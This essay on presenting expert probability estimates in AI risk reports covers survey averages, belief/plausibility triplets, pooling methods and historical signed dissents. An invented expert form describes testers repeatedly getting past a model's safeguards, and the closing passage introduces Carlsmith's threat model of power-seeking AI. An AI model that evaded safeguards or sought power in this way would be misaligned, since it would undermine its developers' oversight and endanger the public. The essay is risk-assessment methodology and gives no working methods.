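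Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable model of how the event happens. In one story, Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel. This also works, at least in part, for asteroid impacts, because asteroids obey known physical laws. We have no comparable theory of AI and the society around it, so forecasters are left with subjective probabilities, and the sceptic has to trust their judgement.

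Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts the open release of AI models owes an explanation to the people who would have used them. An expert estimate of 10% is a poor explanation if the experts can't say how they arrived at it.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to existential risk and public policy. They accept that companies may find such forecasts useful, and Narayanan advises a forecasting project that surveys AI experts. A risk report usually also covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Forecasters can count past cases of some of these, such as large cyberattacks. Their objection is strongest for the section on loss of control.

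A developer that calls a risk "low" is making a guess, just like one that prints 1%, but its guess is harder to check. Printing the experts' individual answers deals with most of the worry about false precision, because hardly anyone would mistake a list of answers from 0.01% to 40% for a measurement. Readers could much more easily make that mistake with a single figure of 7.7%.

Caveats get lost when they are in a separate sentence from the number. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Anyone quoting him can keep the 10% and drop the caveat. A report can make this harder by putting both in one sentence, for example "seven experts' judgements, which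 nobody can check against past cases, have a median of 1%".

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends studying the actual routes to disaster and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" figures. Its two writers have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe and claim no expertise in AI. A risk report that prints the experts' estimates for each step of a scenario gives such critics something specific to dispute.

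### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts for more than a probability. He argues that a single number mixes up randomness and ignorance. Ordinary probabilities often suit cyber intrusions, which are common enough to yield statistics, but he thinks ignorance dominates for existential risk from AI.

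He illustrates the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. How strongly should you expect a star on the next roll?

- You know of one star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- You know of two blanks, so four sides could still have stars. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3.

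An expert can give the same information about a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N, and probability = C/(C + N).

Suppose two experts both put the risk of catastrophe at 1%. One has studied every relevant test and has no ignorance left, so her triplet (weight for catastrophe, weight against it, and ignorance) is [0.01, 0.99, 0]. The other has seen almost no evidence and gives [0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99]. If the report prints only "1%", readers can't see that the Plausibility of catastrophe, which is the weight for it plus the ignorance, is 1% for the first expert and 99% for the second.

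The triplets may also help show where experts disagree. Lohn discusses a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a group of worried experts put it at 25%. The sceptics' triplet could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the worried experts' [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. Nobody asked the groups whether they believed this, but their stated reasons suggest that they also differed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

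The weak point of the probability formula is its assumption that the unseen sides of the die have stars in the same proportion as the seen ones. Someone who gives each unseen side an even chance of having a star gets 1/6 + ½ × 3/6, or 42%, instead of 33%. For the worried experts' triplet, the same change turns 25% into almost 50%. The more ignorance a triplet contains, the more the probability depends on this assumption.

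Combining triplets is even harder. Lohn takes two experts who assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe, and shows the results of interpreting the remaining 85% and 80% in different ways. Dempster's rule and Yager's rule both multiply the experts' numbers together, but they differ in how they handle conflict, meaning the products of one expert's number for catastrophe and the other's for safety. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up everything else, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

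| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty that no catastrophe will happen | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

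These rules are for experts with independent evidence. If the example panel used Dempster's rule and treated the remainders as certainty, its combined estimate would be about one in 130 trillion, because the rule multiplies all seven experts' odds together. If it treated the remainders as ignorance, Belief would be 48%, higher than any expert's answer. Panel members who have all read the same test results are far from independent. Lohn suggests combining their estimates with a version of logarithmic pooling, which keeps the result between the individual assessments.

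Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. He acknowledges that the rules can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results. He thinks Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, or more accurate if reliability is easier to judge than the risk itself.

A developer with a risk limit would still need a single probability. If its limit is 2%, the triplet [0.0001, 0.0099, 0.99] puts Belief far below the limit and Plausibility far above it. The Brier score can't grade a pair of numbers either. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. A risk report can print each expert's answers next to her probability without combining them, which avoids the problems with the combination rules.

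### Median, mean and range

When a panel splits into two camps, one member's answer can move the median from one camp to the other. Suppose three members answer 0.1% and four answer 20%, so the median is 20%. If one of the four changes her answer to 0.1%, the median drops to 0.1%, while the mean falls only from 11.5% to 8.6%. The mean is more sensitive when one member's estimate is far above the others. On the example panel, removing the expert at 40% moves the mean far more than the median.

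Neither figure represents the split panel's opinions well. No member believes the mean of 11.5%, and three of the seven reject the median of 20%. Printing "three say 0.1% and four say 20%" takes less space than explaining the averages and gives readers more information.

Medians also don't add up across categories. Suppose there are three experts and three kinds of catastrophe, of which at most one can happen. Each expert gives 6% to a different kind and 0% to the other two. The median for every kind is 0%, although all three experts agree that the total risk is 6%. A report that prints medians for separate risks should warn readers not to add them up.

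Counting the risks that pass a threshold can hide how many experts put each risk above it. The abstract by Saeri and colleagues counts 18 of 24 risks above 10%. This is easy to remember, but an average can exceed 10% even when most experts' estimates don't. In the example panel, only two members' estimates are above the mean.

A range from the lowest to the highest answer shows disagreement, but it usually widens as the panel grows, because new answers can extend it but not shrink it. For larger panels, the range of the middle half of answers is more stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at most 30%, and another quarter gave at least 81%. The median alone would not have shown this spread.

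Readers may also mistake the experts' range for a margin of error. The middle answers on the example panel run from 0.1% to 10%, but this doesn't mean the true risk has a known chance of lying between those figures. All seven experts' estimates could be too high. If a report also prints each expert's own plausible range, it should show those ranges separately from the spread between experts.

The choice of axis also affects how a chart reads. On an ordinary axis from 0% to 40%, five of the panel's seven answers crowd into the first twentieth of the width. A logarithmic axis, which gives every factor of ten the same width, separates them but makes 10% and 40% look close together. Printing the numbers beside the points lets readers correct for either effect.

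### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known figures on AI extinction risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version of the question.

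AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey round | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 1.8 |

The median doubled between the two rounds, while the mean rose by about an eighth. A newspaper could truthfully report either that the typical researcher had become twice as worried or that the average had hardly changed.

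Part of the jump may come from people's preference for round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the later round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If one or two in a hundred had answered lower, the median would have fallen below 10%, perhaps to the next popular answer. A median can therefore jump even in a large sample when many people choose the same few numbers. The share of respondents at or above several thresholds is more informative, and Portfolio also reports that 26% gave at least 25%.

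Neither average reflects the sample's limits. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, about 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. It thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it used to find participants.

News reports of the earlier round show how a median can be distorted when others repeat it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines presented 5% as a shared belief about extinction, but it was the median of very different opinions, and the question had also covered permanent disempowerment.

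A mean and a median that agree aren't necessarily more trustworthy. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the same question, with a mean of 50.5% and a median in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to who chose to attend. It also mentions the altered wording, the use of bands instead of free answers, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. Bands this wide would be useless for the example panel, because most of its answers would fall in the lowest one.

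Small changes in a question's wording can affect an estimate more than the choice of average does. In the same AI Impacts survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio says the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. A report therefore needs to print the full question next to each estimate.

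### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

An expert can be unsure of her own probability. Suppose she thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, depending on whether a certain safeguard works. Her probability for next year is the average, 5.05%. A colleague who is certain that the risk is 5.05% gives the same answer, but a test of the safeguard would greatly change her estimate and not his. If the report prints her two scenarios, the developer can see which test to run.

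Lohn warns that asking for a whole distribution imposes a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. For a yes-or-no event, a probability and a sentence on what would change it are often enough. Distributions are more useful for quantities such as the damage an incident would cause.

The organiser then has to combine the experts' curves by averaging either their probabilities or their quantiles (the values that the quantity stays below with a given probability). The two methods can give very different results. Suppose damage is measured on a scale where 0 means $1 million and each further unit multiplies the damage by ten, so 4 means $10 billion. Two experts each give a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4.

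Averaging the probabilities gives a curve with two humps. Its centre is 2, and its variance is the experts' average variance plus the variance between their centres:

1 + ½[(0 − 2)² + (4 − 2)²] = 1 + 4 = 5.

If two experts give normal distributions with a variance of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 4, averaging their quantiles gives a single peak midway between them. For any quantile z of the standard normal distribution, the experts' matching quantiles are z and 4 + z, which average 2 + z. The result is a normal distribution centred on 2 with a variance of 1, just as if both experts had agreed on it.

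| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of damage above $1 billion | 42% | 16% |
| Chance of damage above $10 billion | 25% | 2.3% |
| Chance of damage above $100 billion | 7.9% | 0.13% |

Averaging the two experts' probabilities gives a chance of more than $100 billion in damage nearly sixty times higher than averaging their quantiles does. That level of damage is one of the thresholds for a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts. If the organiser had asked the two experts directly about it, they would have answered about 0.00003% and 15.9%. Those answers average 7.9%, the same result as averaging the probabilities.

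Quantile averaging is still useful when the experts' curves mostly overlap. It is a poor choice for a risk report whose experts disagree about whether an extreme loss is possible, because it removes most of the probability from the losses readers want to know about. With any method, the organiser can print the experts' separate curves behind the combined one, so that readers can see whether a single hump comes from agreement among the experts or from the method.

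### A specimen entry

A panel of seven is small enough to print in full. An entry for the example panel could look like this, with invented dates and an invented limit of 2%:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the probability that, during 2027, at least one incident (a) kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, and (b) would not have reached that scale if the company had never built Model M? Assume that the company offers M to the public throughout the year with the safeguards in Annex A running, and does not publish the model for download. Include misuse, accidents, harm from stolen copies and anything M does without instructions. |
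| Dates | First private estimates: 2–6 November 2026. Final estimates, after discussion: 16 November 2026 |
| Panel size | 7 experts, from 11 invitations. Annex B lists their employers, shareholdings and grants |
| Final estimates | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 40% |
| Median | 1% |
| Mean | 7.7%. On 19 October 2026, before the first estimates arrived, the company chose the mean as the figure to compare with its limit of 2% |
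| Without the highest estimate | Median 0.75%, mean 2.3% |
| Without the lowest estimate | Median 1.5%, mean 8.9% |
| Status | Judgements about an event with no past cases. The spread is disagreement between experts, not a margin of error |
| Reasons | Members' signed appendices. Annex C gives the first private estimates |

The dated line on the mean shows that the company chose to use the mean before it saw the answers. The rows without the highest and lowest estimates show that the mean stays above 2% even if readers dismiss the most worried expert.

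The entry should include the dates of the estimates because a report's publication date can mislead readers. The AI Impacts answers from December 2024 were 21 months old when they were published. If the company changes the safeguards in Annex A, the estimates no longer apply, and it should ask the panel for new ones.

For a panel of hundreds, the organiser can replace the list of estimates with the quartiles and a chart, and put the anonymous answers in a data file. He should also write the summary version himself, since journalists will otherwise shorten the entry to one number. For a panel of seven, it could read, "Seven experts put the chance of a large incident in 2027 between 0.01% and 40%, with a median of 1% and a mean of 7.7%."

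## Signed dissents and individual appendices

The specimen entry shows that one expert put the risk at 40%, but she explains why only in her signed appendix. In a signed appendix, a named person or group gives an estimate or a dissent, with reasons. Accident investigators and intelligence agencies have printed such statements for decades, but climate scientists have mostly avoided them. The best-known dissents show what happens to a good argument placed at the back of a report. We can't use them to estimate how often dissenters are right, because they are famous partly for having turned out to be right.

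### Forms of dissent

| Form | What readers get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote | An objection to one claim | Too short for much reasoning, and easy to skip |
| Separate statement | The full argument of one person or group | Readers may not know how many others agree |
| Annex of individual views | Statements from all members who chose to write one | Silence could mean agreement or lack of time |
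| Estimates from every member | A number from everyone, dissenting or not | Numbers alone don't explain anything |

A panel can combine these forms. If it asks every member for an estimate, nobody has to decide whether her disagreement justifies a dissent. This also captures the views of members who would never think of themselves as dissenters. On the example panel, the expert at 40% is above the median by a factor of 40, but the expert at 0.01% is below it by a factor of 100. If the report included only objections, the worried expert would probably write one and the relaxed expert wouldn't, although his estimate needs explaining just as much.

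### Feynman's appendix on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers traced the accident to a failed seal in a booster rocket and found serious flaws in the decision to launch. The commission ended its report by urging the government and the public to keep supporting NASA.

The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, wrote his own report. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Rogers tried to persuade him to tone it down, and Feynman threatened to resign if the commission left it out. The commission printed it as Appendix F.

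Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* begins with the disagreement within NASA over the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Estimates ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

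Feynman then compared the estimates with the flight record of solid-fuel rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

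For the main engines, he collected four estimates of the chance that they would cause a mission to fail:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

With the last estimate taken as 1.5 in 100, the arithmetic mean of the four is about 1 in 220 and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 2,100. Reporting only one of these averages would have hidden the most useful fact in the table, that the two lowest estimates came from the manufacturer and from the managers who ran the program.

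Feynman also explained how managers had become so confident. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a booster seal to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests had shown that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. Feynman compared taking comfort from earlier flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

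Later flights supported the engineers' estimate. NASA flew the shuttle another 110 times after Challenger and lost one more, Columbia, in 2003. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as management claimed, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights would have been about 0.1%. At 1 in 100, it would have been 67%. One accident isn't enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from 1 in 200, but it is strong evidence against management's figure.

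The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA* described the appendix after the commission had released its main report but before the appendix was out, and quoted Feynman's charge that NASA exaggerated safety "to the point of fantasy". The appendix's effect on NASA is less clear. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found little to no progress over two decades towards integrated, independent analysis of the shuttle's risks.

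### The annex to the Return to Flight report

After the Columbia accident, NASA set up a task group of about 25 people to check whether it had made the 15 improvements that the accident board wanted before the next launch. In *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, Kestenbaum (2005) reported that the group counted 12 of the 15 as complete and told NASA before the launch that it had no "show-stopping concerns". When Discovery took off on 26 July 2005, a piece of foam weighing about a pound, similar to the piece that had destroyed Columbia, came off its fuel tank and narrowly missed it.

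The final report came out three weeks later with an annex of members' personal observations, which NASA had asked for. Its contents page lists ten sets of observations by 14 named people (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005). Some were a paragraph or a page long. The longest joint statement, by seven members, filled about 20 of the report's 216 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*.

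The seven did not dispute the count of 12. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, argued that checking the recommendations one at a time gave an impression of accomplishment that hid how badly NASA had managed the whole effort. They were therefore questioning whether the group had answered the right question, and no pooled estimate could have recorded that objection.

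Much of their evidence concerned how NASA judged risk:

- Managers kept setting launch dates a few months away. Engineers said they would have chosen different solutions if they had known they had two years.
- Officials called the redesigned fuel tank "safer" or even "fixed", although nobody had measured how safe the old tank was or how much the new one improved on it.
- NASA built more than 20 computer models. The ones it used most to assess debris gave single figures without any uncertainty, and each fed its result into the next.
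- A document meant to explain which risks NASA had accepted for the flight listed no authors and carried no approval signatures.

NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, asked for the statement to go into the report. He told reporters that leaving it out would have made NASA look unwilling to hear criticism. He declined to endorse it until officials had considered all of the group's advice, and he denied its claim that he had personally stopped a launch planned for May. NASA postponed the next flight because of the foam. The dissent may have added to the pressure, but nothing in the public record links it to a decision.

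Crippen and colleagues wrote that they had made all their observations before the launch. William Readdy, the official who had led the return to flight, complained in Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) that they had rewritten the statement after liftoff, which he called "second guessing in the extreme". A copy lodged with an outsider before the launch would have shown whether they had. The same precaution would help anyone writing an AI risk estimate, because a warning counts for much less if critics can suggest that it came after the first bad news.

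### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the American government the joint view of its intelligence agencies. An agency that still has a reservation at the end of the process "takes a footnote", as Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003). The footnote can run from a few words to several pages.

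In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They relied heavily on its attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The parts that the government later declassified contain several objections, in very different places:

| Objection | Agency | Where it appeared |
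|---|---|---|
| The tubes are probably not for the nuclear program | Energy Department | In parentheses straight after the claim |
| Iraq's new drones are mainly for reconnaissance | Air Force intelligence | In the list of main judgments |
| There is no compelling case that Iraq has a full nuclear weapons program, and the tubes are probably for artillery rockets | State Department's intelligence bureau | In a separate statement after the main judgments |
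| Claims that Iraq sought uranium in Africa are "highly dubious" | State Department's intelligence bureau | In an annex on page 84 |

The objection was hard to find because it came sixty pages after the agencies' description of the uranium reports on page 24, at the end of a passage headed "Iraq's Attempts to Acquire Aluminum Tubes". In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

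That July, when a reporter asked how Bush and Rice could have been unaware of the doubts, a senior official answered that they "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003). The objection to the tubes did reach senior officials. Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose department's analysts had objected, mentioned the disagreement when he spoke to the UN Security Council a week after Bush's speech, and left out the uranium story altogether. National Journal (2006) reported that Bush, too, had heard about the objections to the tubes, although officials had said otherwise.

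The public had even less chance to weigh the dissent. A week before Congress was due to vote on using force, the CIA released an unclassified version. Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the two versions and called the differences striking. The public one noted that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that these included the Energy Department, whose experts knew most about centrifuges. Its editors had also removed phrases such as "we judge", which made opinions read like facts. Officials told Senate staff that they cut these phrases "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

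The official at the July briefing defended the president's silence about the dissent. He argued that a president who had to disclose every disagreement would have to mention the adviser who wanted an $18 billion tax cut instead of a $20 billion one. That comparison is weak because the adviser has a different preference, while the State Department doubted that the evidence supported a factual claim. The official also pointed out that the State Department was only one of six agencies. This argument is not much stronger, since the department had relied on the Energy Department's technical experts. But he fairly noted that the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, which was a reason not to rely on the most reassuring view.

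After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear program and concluded that the tubes were for rockets, so the bureau had been right about the tubes. The inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either, but the declassified judgments contain no State Department objection to the claim that Iraq had such weapons.

### The climate panel's missing disagreement

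The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, writes its reports by consensus. In its 2007 report, the authors estimated that the world would eventually warm by 2.0°C to 4.5°C if carbon dioxide doubled. They called this range "likely", which they defined as a probability of at least 66%. If the remaining probability is split evenly, the chance of more than 4.5°C is up to 17%. The authors gave no figure for that chance and wrote only that such values "cannot be excluded".

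Socolow (2011), in *High-consequence outcomes and internal disagreements*, set out to learn why. He was drafting advice for American policymakers and wanted to use the 17%, which he pointed out is the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette. One of the report's leaders, Martin Manning, told him that the experts had split. Some thought warming above 4.5°C very unlikely, which Socolow took to mean about 5%, while others thought nobody could determine the upper end. Manning had drawn a chart for the authors, which they never published, labelling the disputed region both "17%" and "Cannot be excluded".

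Eleven published analyses from about the same time show a similar split. The chance of exceeding 4.5°C is between 3% and 9% in five of them, between 22% and 28% in four, and 14% and 48% in the other two. The average is between 15% and 20%, close to the figure the authors avoided, but only one analysis is near it. Socolow proposed that the IPCC write plainly that some authors put the probability at 17% and others at 5%, and explain why. He thought "two camps co-exist" would tell readers more than a statement that consensus was hard to reach.

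Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues had made a broader version of this criticism in *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 article in *Science*. They argued that the drive for consensus often leads experts to set aside uncertainties about how a system works. Their main example was the same IPCC report's projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. That range left out the possibility that worried many specialists most, that ice sheets would slide into the sea faster, because the IPCC authors could not agree on how to model it.

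The IPCC's procedures already told lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they could not reconcile with the consensus, but Socolow found this rule "relatively well hidden" in an annex. In its next report, in 2013, the panel gave no best estimate of warming from doubled carbon dioxide and explained in a footnote that the lines of evidence did not agree. That was more candid, but readers still could not tell which authors held which views.

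Consensus wording can hide disagreement even when everyone follows the rules. Socolow gives the example of two pediatricians who put the chance that a girl will reach a certain height at 93% and 81%. On the IPCC's scale, both could call it "likely", although the first believes it is "very likely".

### Signatures and anonymity at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes both anonymous forecasts and named dissents. Four times a year, up to 19 officials each write down where they think interest rates should go, and the Fed shows their answers as unlabelled dots on a chart. Twelve officials vote on the rate at each meeting, and the public statement names anyone who voted against the decision and gives the rate they preferred.

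Anonymity doesn't protect an outlier in such a small group. In September 2025, one dot for the end of the year was far below the rest. Commentators immediately attributed it to Stephen Miran, who had joined the board that week and was the only member to vote for a larger rate cut. On a panel of seven, colleagues would work out just as quickly who gave the 40% estimate.

Named votes have a different weakness because people save dissents for serious disagreements. The economist Ellen Meade compared votes with transcripts of the committee's meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members disagreed with the chairman's proposal in discussion about 30% of the time but voted against it only about 7.5% of the time, so the votes alone miss about three quarters of the disagreement.

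Researchers could also study how publicity changes what people are willing to say, because most members did not know until 1993 that the Fed kept transcripts of their discussions. That autumn, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan acknowledged that the transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years.

Meade and David Stasavage studied the effect of this change in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008). They read what each member said about Greenspan's interest-rate proposals and recorded whether the speaker agreed. Members became less likely to voice disagreement once they knew the public would read their words. A comparison of the years before and after 1993 can't exclude other causes, such as a calmer economy or Greenspan's growing reputation.

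In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat dealt with part of this problem by comparing new members with experienced ones. They reasoned that newcomers have more of a reputation to make and so should react more strongly to publicity. The comparison cancels out any change that affected both groups equally, such as a change in the economy. They measured what each person talked about using software that sorts the words in a text into topics.

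Newcomers prepared better after 1993, covering more topics and referring to more data when they discussed the economy. But in policy discussions, they interrupted less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. The researchers then measured how often the topics one member raised appeared in what others said later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential, so the researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed conformity. They did not measure whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

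Publishing a transcript also exposes panel members more than publishing their signed estimates does. Members have good reason to stay quiet if their half-formed remarks will be published, but they can word a signed appendix carefully. The Fed's experience is therefore a better argument for keeping a panel's discussion private than for leaving its final estimates unsigned.

In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their opinions on political questions. People who expected to justify their opinions to someone whose views they knew tended to move towards those views. Those who expected to justify them to someone whose views they didn't know thought about the questions in more complex ways and considered more objections. People who learned only after committing to an opinion that they would have to justify it mostly looked for reasons why they had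 been right.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability encouraged self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People had to know before forming an opinion that they would be accountable, and they could not know the audience's views. The audience also had to be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how people reached their judgments. An organiser can create most of these conditions. The organiser should tell the experts at the start that they will sign their final estimates and explain their reasoning to outside reviewers, and should not tell them what the developer's managers believe.

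Some experts can't sign safely, and others may refuse to join a panel if they have to sign. An outside auditor could check such an expert's qualifications and financial interests and confirm them in the report without naming the expert. Readers then couldn't look up the expert's record, so the organiser should allow anonymity only as an exception and print how many members asked for it.

### False balance, cover and retaliation

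If a report prints one long dissent after a summary of the majority view, readers may picture two equal sides. Derek Koehler tested this in experiments published in 2016. Participants saw how many experts on a panel held each view of an economic question, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling strong expert agreement from weak, even though they had also seen the exact numbers. Adding "six of seven members disagree" to an AI risk report won't fix the problem by itself. It would be better to print a statement of the same length from every member, so that readers see the dissent as one view in seven.

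A dissent can also protect the people it criticises. A developer that publishes an alarming appendix can claim to have listened even if it changes nothing, and after a disaster it can say that it warned everyone. The simplest remedy is to publish a named manager's reply beside each appendix, accepting or rejecting each point and committing to dates for any changes. An appendix can protect its author too, because a vague warning of "grave concerns" will look wise if something goes wrong and nobody will remember it otherwise. An author who has to give a probability risks criticism for setting it too high or too low.

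Employees who dissent are at greater risk of retaliation than outsiders like Feynman. The night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, refused to sign the launch recommendation, and a superior signed it instead. McDonald later told the commission about the doubts within the company. The company removed him from his post and reinstated him only after pressure from Congress.

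AI developers have had financial ways to discourage criticism. In 2024, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing employees could lose vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. California's SB 53 now protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger, but an outside expert on a panel depends mainly on her contract for protection. The contract should guarantee her fee whatever she writes and let her publish her appendix, without trade secrets or dangerous technical details, if the developer leaves it out of the report.

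### A template for a signed appendix

A dissent is most useful if readers can see exactly where its author disagrees with the majority. Here is a completed form for the expert who estimated 40%, using the question from the specimen entry. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 40% |
| Plausible range | 15% to 60% |
| First private estimate | 50%, on 4 November 2026. Lowered after a colleague showed that two of the targets considered had better backups than assumed |
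| Where the author parts from the majority | The majority expects the safeguards in Annex A to hold, or the company to repair them within days. The author expects criminals to find a way past them that keeps working for at least a month |
| Calculation | Lasting way past the safeguards: 80%. A criminal group then uses M against a power or water system: 75%. The attack passes the threshold, and would not have done so without M: 60%. Together: 36%. All other routes: 6%. Combined, if independent: 40% |
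| Evidence | Log of outside tests, September 2026. Nine of 12 testers got past the safeguards, and five of their methods still worked on 2 November. The log is confidential, and four panel members have read it |
| What would lower the estimate | A month of outside testing in which no method works for more than a day. The first figure would fall to 10% and the total to 10% |
| What would raise it | A confirmed criminal attack on a power or water system that used a comparable model |
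| Interests | No shares in any AI company. Paid $8,000 for this panel. Research grant until 2027 from a foundation that campaigns for stricter AI laws |
| Signature | Judith Brandt, security engineer, 16 November 2026. Copy lodged with the outside auditor the same day |

The organiser can use the calculation to test how much the stated disagreement matters. Suppose the majority puts the chance of a lasting way past the safeguards at 5%. If that figure replaces Brandt's and her other numbers stay the same, the total falls from 40% to 8%. The safeguards therefore account for most of her disagreement with the majority, and the developer could pay for the month of testing that would help resolve it.

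But 8% is still well above the panel's median of 1%. Most of it is the 6% that Brandt gives to all other routes, and she gives no evidence for that figure on her form. The organiser should send the form back and ask her to explain the 6% before the report is printed. He should also send back the form of the expert who gave 0.01%, and ask him to explain why even the testers' log doesn't worry him.

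## Outside reviews and named estimates in AI risk reports so far

No AI developer appears to have published a form like Judith Brandt's. The nearest real example comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that asked outsiders to review a 2021 report on AI risk and give their own probabilities. Anthropic has since published outside reviews of its risk reports, but those reviewers give their verdicts in words. When judging these documents, it helps to know whether people formed their estimates independently, whether readers can see how far the estimates differ, and whether someone who disagreed could publish without the company editing the text.

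### The named reviewers of Carlsmith's report

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* while working for Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. He divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each of which assumes the earlier ones:

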